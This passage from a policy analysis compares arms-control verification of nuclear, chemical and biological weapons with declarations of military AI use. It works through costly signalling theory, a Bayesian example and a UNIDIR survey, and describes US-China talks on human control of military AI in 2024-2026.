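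Other governments learned the most about the Soviet biological weapons programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, a director of one of Biopreparat's institutes who defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992, and Russia's declaration that year finally reported past weapons work. Russia, Britain and the United States then agreed to visit one another's sites, but the visits ended in the 1990s without access to Russia's military biological laboratories.

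Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent years negotiating a system of inspections. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would endanger defence and commercial secrets. A new working group has been discussing verification since 2023, and the topic was still on its agenda in March 2026 (UNIDIR, 2026). At their annual meeting in December 2025, members could not even agree to discuss matters of substance. CBW Events reported that none of the dozen or so delegations that spoke explicitly supported Russia's position in the procedural dispute, but members decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision.

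### How AI compares

The table compares the three technologies with general-purpose AI. The conversion times are rough and assume that the state has already prepared.

| | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological | General-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a material to count? | Yes, uranium and plutonium | Partly: listed chemicals, but chlorine is everywhere | Hardly, because germs multiply | Chips, but not copies of a model |
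| How many sites? | Over 1,000 under IAEA safeguards | About 5,000 open to industrial inspection | Countless laboratories and factories | Few huge data centres, but many places that could run a finished model |
| How fast is conversion? | Days to a year, depending on the material | Hours for chlorine, longer for nerve agents | Days or weeks to grow an agent | Minutes to hours for a new user, months if the use needs new hardware |
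| Is the forbidden purpose agreed? | Yes, for most treaty members | Mostly | Yes in principle, but defence research can look like weapons work | No |

Chips are the closest equivalent of uranium, but they carry no similar evidence of how they were used. Inspectors can tell from dust in a centrifuge hall how far a state enriched its uranium, even years later. A chip that chose targets yesterday looks the same as one that summarised stock reports. Accounting can also reveal that a kilogram of plutonium is missing, but not that someone has copied a model, because the original is still there.

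The number of sites makes AI easier to monitor only while the largest data centres are what matter. A rival that fears the training of a new frontier model has relatively few places to watch. If it fears that 50 analysts are using a finished model, its problem is closer to finding a biological laboratory. Opening a data centre to inspectors is also riskier than opening a reactor, because AI is much more integrated.

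Declarations of use are also less reassuring for AI because some new uses can begin within hours. The closest chemical parallel is chlorine, which Syria turned into a weapon without needing to hide a nerve-agent factory.

The greatest difference may be that states have not agreed which uses of AI to forbid. Targeting with AI is not banned, so a rival that caught the navy doing it could prove the declaration false, but not that the navy had built an illegal weapon. The two states would first have to write their own list of forbidden uses, and CIRUS shows the risk of settling for a word that each reads differently. "Logistics", for example, might or might not include working out which ships could be ready to attack by Friday.

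Even after states agree on a permitted purpose, they may dispute for years what it covers. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, and more than 120 hostages died. The Chemical Weapons Convention permits some chemicals for law enforcement, and its members argued about whether this included such drugs until 2021, when a majority decided that using them as aerosols was not legitimate law enforcement.

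Of the three, biology is probably the closest match for AI use, because in both fields ordinary work is spread across many places and can quickly be turned to another purpose. Vaynman and Volpe put modern biotechnology in their "dead zone" for arms control, and they expect AI to fall there too. But the chemical convention may be a better comparison for training large models, since verifiers could combine a test of purpose with limits on something they can count.

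### Catching cheats and calming rivals

A declaration helps inspectors catch cheating when it gives them a specific claim to check against measurements. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single batch, but IAEA samples pointed to several batches over several years. North Korea then refused to let inspectors into two waste sites that might have settled the question, and it tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

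Syria's declaration also exposed contradictions, whereas the Soviet returns exposed nothing because nobody had the right to check them. There is therefore fairly good evidence that a declaration can help to detect cheating when inspectors can take samples and visit sites, but little evidence that an unchecked declaration does.

It is much harder to show that declarations have reduced fear. Vaynman and Volpe give one of the better examples, from the negotiations over the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage. But they also thought inspections would give Moscow less reason to attack, by letting it confirm that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb. This is good evidence of what the officials expected, but it does not show that Soviet leaders felt safer.

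Argentina and Brazil seem to have become less suspicious of each other. Each had a secretive enrichment programme in the 1980s. From 1987 their presidents visited each other's nuclear plants, and in 1991 the two countries set up a joint agency in which each country's inspectors check the other's sites. Neither country built a bomb. But both had already returned to civilian rule and were seeking closer economic ties, so the inspections may have done more to confirm good relations than to create them.

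The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission thinks that IAEA safeguards now provide "credible assurances" that countries are honouring their obligations. Canada's decision to resume nuclear trade with India lends some support to this view, although Canada also had a commercial interest in doing so. Shearer and colleagues are much less confident about the biological exchange, which has no inspectors.

The wider record leaves it unclear how much inspections limited the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and today nine do. Inspections probably helped, since a government is more willing to give up nuclear weapons if it can see that its neighbours have done the same. But Vaynman and Volpe also describe research that credits US and Soviet pressure on other countries to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and American allies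 had a promise of US protection.

Iraq is the clearest case of inspections that failed to reassure. In March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The finding was correct, but the United States, which Iraq had deceived before 1991, invaded less than two weeks later.

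## Whether a true declaration changes a rival's mind

The IAEA was right about Iraq in 2003 but could not persuade Washington. A true declaration about AI could fail in the same way, because a rival learns very little from a declaration that a hostile state would also have made.

### Cheap and costly signals

Political scientists call a message cheap talk if sending it requires no sacrifice, so a liar can send it as easily as an honest state. A costly signal is an action that a hostile state would be reluctant to take. Andrew Kydd explains in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) how such signals can build trust between rivals. The action has to require enough sacrifice to deter a state that is planning aggression, but not so much that it also deters a state that only wants security.

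Kydd applies this to the end of the Cold War. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. A government that planned to invade West Germany would have wanted those tanks, so Western governments had good reason to take the announcement seriously. To reassure a rival, a step has to be one that would mainly hinder hostile states, which is why, as Patell and Guest argue, merely spending money on reassurance proves little.

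In *Realists as Optimists* (1994), Charles Glaser describes three ways a state can show peaceful aims. It can agree to limit offensive weapons, rely on defensive ones, or hold smaller forces than it thinks it needs. Relying on defensive weapons is the least painful, but it reassures a rival only if defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. Evan Braden Montgomery is more pessimistic, arguing in *Breaking Out of the Security Dilemma* (2006) that a concession large enough to convince a rival usually leaves the state in danger if the rival turns out to be hostile. A state can escape this problem only in narrow conditions, one of which is that offence and defence are easy to tell apart, and this is mostly not true of general-purpose models.

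The navy in the sample declaration could send either kind of signal. Its statement that Model A only orders spare parts is easy to make whether or not it is true. Keeping Model A off every network that carries sensor data, and letting a rival confirm this, would set back a navy that planned to use it for targeting. A navy that only wanted the model to order spare parts would lose little in peacetime. But if war came, it might need ten weeks to prepare the model for targeting, which is Montgomery's problem.

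### A worked example

Suppose a rival thinks a state is as likely to be hostile as peaceful. The rival expects a peaceful state to declare peaceful use 90% of the time and a hostile state to do so 60% of the time. With 100 states of each kind, 90 peaceful states and 60 hostile ones would make the declaration. Of those 150 states, 60% are peaceful, so the declaration raises the rival's estimate that the state is peaceful from 50% to only 60%.

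Now suppose that inspectors expose 50 of the 60 hostile states, so that only 10% of all hostile states have a declaration that survives. That leaves 90 peaceful states and 10 hostile ones, and the rival's belief that a remaining state is peaceful rises to 90%.

The general rule is

odds of peaceful intent afterwards = odds beforehand × (P ÷ H)

Here P is the chance that a peaceful state makes a declaration that survives any checking, and H is the chance that a hostile one does. The unchecked declaration multiplies the rival's odds that the state is peaceful by 1.5, and the checked one multiplies them by 9. How much this changes the rival's mind depends on what it believed beforehand.

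| Belief in peaceful intent beforehand | After an unchecked declaration | After a checked declaration |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 90% |
| 20% | 27% | 69% |
| 5% | 7% | 32% |

Even after a good inspection, a very suspicious rival would think the state was probably hostile. Inspections also carry a risk for honest states. If the inspectors wrongly failed one peaceful state in ten, nine peaceful states would fail along with the 50 hostile ones, and a rival would think a failed state had only a 15% chance of being peaceful.

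### What the belief is worth a month later

The 90% describes the day of the check. Suppose that on each later day there is a 1% chance that a crisis or a change of leaders turns a peaceful state towards military use. If it can switch overnight, the chance that its AI is still in peaceful use after 30 days is

0.9 × 0.99³⁰ ≈ 67%

The rival is then only slightly more confident than an unchecked declaration would have made it on the first day. The 1% daily rate is invented and would be high in quiet times. At 0.1% a day, the rival's confidence after a month would be 87%. If the switch took ten weeks, a state that changed its mind after the check could not finish within the month, so the rival could remain 90% confident. Another check would also restore the rival's confidence, but between checks the rival depends on having enough warning to respond.

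Fast repurposing also helps a hostile state that keeps to its declaration for now and so passes every check. If 30 of the 60 hostile states did this, and inspectors caught the same proportion of the rest, 35 hostile states would pass. The rival's belief would then reach only 72%, even on the day of the check. A hostile state loses little by waiting if it can switch in an afternoon. It loses more if it must also give up the connections, data and training it would need later.

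### How people read reassuring signals

The calculation also assumes that everyone draws the same conclusion from the same evidence, and experiments suggest they don't. *The Price of Peace* (2020), by Joshua Kertzer, Brian Rathbun and Nina Srinivasan Rathbun, reports two survey experiments on the American public about the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The costly signal changed views most among people who had needed the least reassurance, so it pushed opinions further apart. If officials respond the same way, a declaration about AI would do most to reassure those who already favoured cooperation.

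Evidence on military AI itself is scarcer. In 2025 Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz reported survey experiments in which British members of parliament and citizens considered a crisis over a Russian invasion of Estonia. They found that nuclear threats could be more credible when an automated system would carry them out. This suggests that people judge a state partly by how much control it leaves to humans. But the participants were judging threats, and a promise of human control might not reassure them. There seems to be no published experiment in which officials read a declaration of AI use, with and without checks, and then reported how threatened they felt.

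### What states said they would accept

The closest evidence on governments comes from UNIDIR. In late May 2024 it brought delegates from every UN regional group to a closed workshop and surveyed them on the ten measures in Puscas's list. The delegates scored each way of carrying out a measure from 1 (none) to 4 (high) on acceptability (whether it was politically acceptable and feasible) and on how much good they expected it to do. The table shows some of the average scores.

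| Measure | Acceptability | Expected impact |
|---|---|---|
| Commit publicly to writing a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Share best practices for testing AI | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Hold military talks on scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Agree principles for high-risk uses, such as where not to use AI | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Publish the steps in legal reviews of AI weapons | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Adopt a code of conduct for autonomous weapons | 3.0 | 3.2 |
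| Create a UN group of experts on these measures | 2.5 | 2.7 |

The delegates found it easiest to accept a national strategy, which reveals little about any particular system. They expected the most from agreements about specific high-risk uses. Puscas suggests that these agreements scored lower on acceptability because they would involve a political commitment, whereas military talks would address similar risks without one. This is mildly encouraging for declarations of use, which also give information without necessarily limiting anything. But a declaration would be more specific than talks about scenarios, and so harder to accept.

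The survey didn't ask about declarations of who uses a model and for what. The scores are forecasts by people who had not tried the measures, and most of the differences between scores are small. Puscas calls the results illustrative and warns that a larger group might have answered differently. The workshop rules kept countries' views anonymous, so the averages can't show whether the states that most need to reassure each other agreed. Some participants said they found most of the measures desirable in theory but scored them by what seemed feasible at the time.

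### The United States and China, 2024 to 2026

In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in Lonergan). The statement concerns how AI is used, but neither government described how AI supported its nuclear forces or offered a way to check.

In May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing and agreed to hold talks on AI. The talks began that September as part of a trade negotiation, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), which cites China's commerce ministry. Later that month, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments agreed on the incident channel and another exchange by November. Lonergan notes that China's account of the visit included the principle that AI must stay under human control, while the American account listed the dialogue and the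 channel.

The two sides also described the November agenda differently. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent expected them to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to Chinese state media, listed three likely subjects: how to grade risks, which incidents to report and how quickly, and how to involve more countries. Testing methods concern capability, while keeping human judgment in command is a control on use. Neither agenda included exchanging information on who was using which models.

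The presidents discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but it is less clear whether the officials' exchange took place. Five days later, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese business publication Caixin, still described the exchange as due in November. Neither government appears to have announced by early December that it had happened.

The Shenzhen meeting did touch on how AI is used. Bessent announced the next day that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). But his descriptions of the agreement varied. One covered "any military decisions", while another said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A drone that chose its own target during a battle would break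 the broader version but might comply with the narrower one, if a person had launched the operation.

Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured at least "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) observed that neither side had explained how the military agreement would work more than a week after the meeting. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

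By Kydd's standard, the Shenzhen pledge offers little reassurance, because a government that planned to automate most of its targeting could also promise to involve a human somewhere in the process. Each side can still cite the pledge against the other, as with any published rule, but there is no public evidence that it has changed how either military plans.

Each government could also study behaviour by the other that required more sacrifice than a pledge. The US rule on Chinese companies' remote use of American chips took effect on the day the presidents met. When Bessent announced the pledge in an interview, he also argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead to defend against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A Chinese official could reasonably give the chip rule more weight than the pledge, because American companies lose sales when the rule is enforced.

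### When disclosure alarms

In the worked example, ten peaceful states and 40 hostile ones make no declaration, so a rival should lower its belief that a silent state is peaceful from 50% to 20%. The rival's belief rises by ten percentage points for the three-quarters of states that declare and falls by 30 for the quarter that stay silent, so the average is still 50%. Declarations can help a rival tell peaceful states from hostile ones, but they can't make it more trusting of all states at once if it interprets the evidence correctly.

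The same reasoning applies to a gap within a declaration. If the navy described its AI for logistics, maintenance and recruitment but left the line on targeting blank, a rival would suspect it had something to hide. Economists have studied a similar pattern in markets, where customers assume the worst about any quality a seller could prove but doesn't mention. The inference is weaker between armed forces, because a peaceful navy also has good reasons to keep its targeting secret. A state could weaken it further by deciding which subjects to withhold before it had anything to hide, and withholding them every year.

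A complete and true declaration can also alarm a rival by revealing that AI does more than the rival had assumed. Suppose a rival believes officers choose targets by hand, and the navy declares that Model A drafts every target list and an officer approves it. The navy may mean to emphasise the officer's approval, but the rival may notice that the navy can now find targets much faster and that a fault in one model could affect every list. The rival might respond by moving its forces more often, or by adopting a similar system before testing it properly.

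This risk is greatest for a first declaration, when the rival has nothing to compare it with. A system that the navy has used for five years may look like a sudden expansion because the rival has just learned of it. Giving the date each use began would help, as would explaining the entries in private before publishing them. If the truth is more threatening than the rival had guessed, neither step helps, and the declaration leaves the rival less reassured than before.

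### What each side wants to learn and fears to reveal

The table combines officials' statements with inferences from them, since neither government has published a list of what it wants to know.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to learn | Whether the state directs cyberattacks that use Chinese models; how far the army has adopted commercial models | What American forces do with commercial models on classified networks; whether an American laboratory has lost control of a model |
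| Fears to reveal | What its technical lead consists of; how its forces find targets; how much they depend on a few companies | How short it is of advanced chips; how it uses AI to protect the Communist Party's rule |

Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in building its own chips. A Chinese declaration that named the chips used for each model would help Washington judge whether its export controls were working and where to tighten them. China could leave the chips out, but a verifier who wanted hardware evidence would still have to learn about them. Lonergan adds that China's government sees AI as a risk to the regime, the party and international security. It would therefore probably resist any inspection that might reveal how it monitors its own citizens, even if the inspection was about naval uses of AI.

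Disclosure is difficult for the United States partly for commercial reasons. China would learn what to copy from an account of which military tasks suit commercial models, as it would from an account of automated research.

The two governments' interests seem closest on nuclear command. Lonergan identifies it as a concern they share, and both have already accepted the principle of human control. Each could go further than the 2024 statement by declaring, for example, that no AI system can send a launch order, and explaining which officers would have to confirm one. But turning that declaration into a costly signal would require inspections of the networks that both governments guard most closely.
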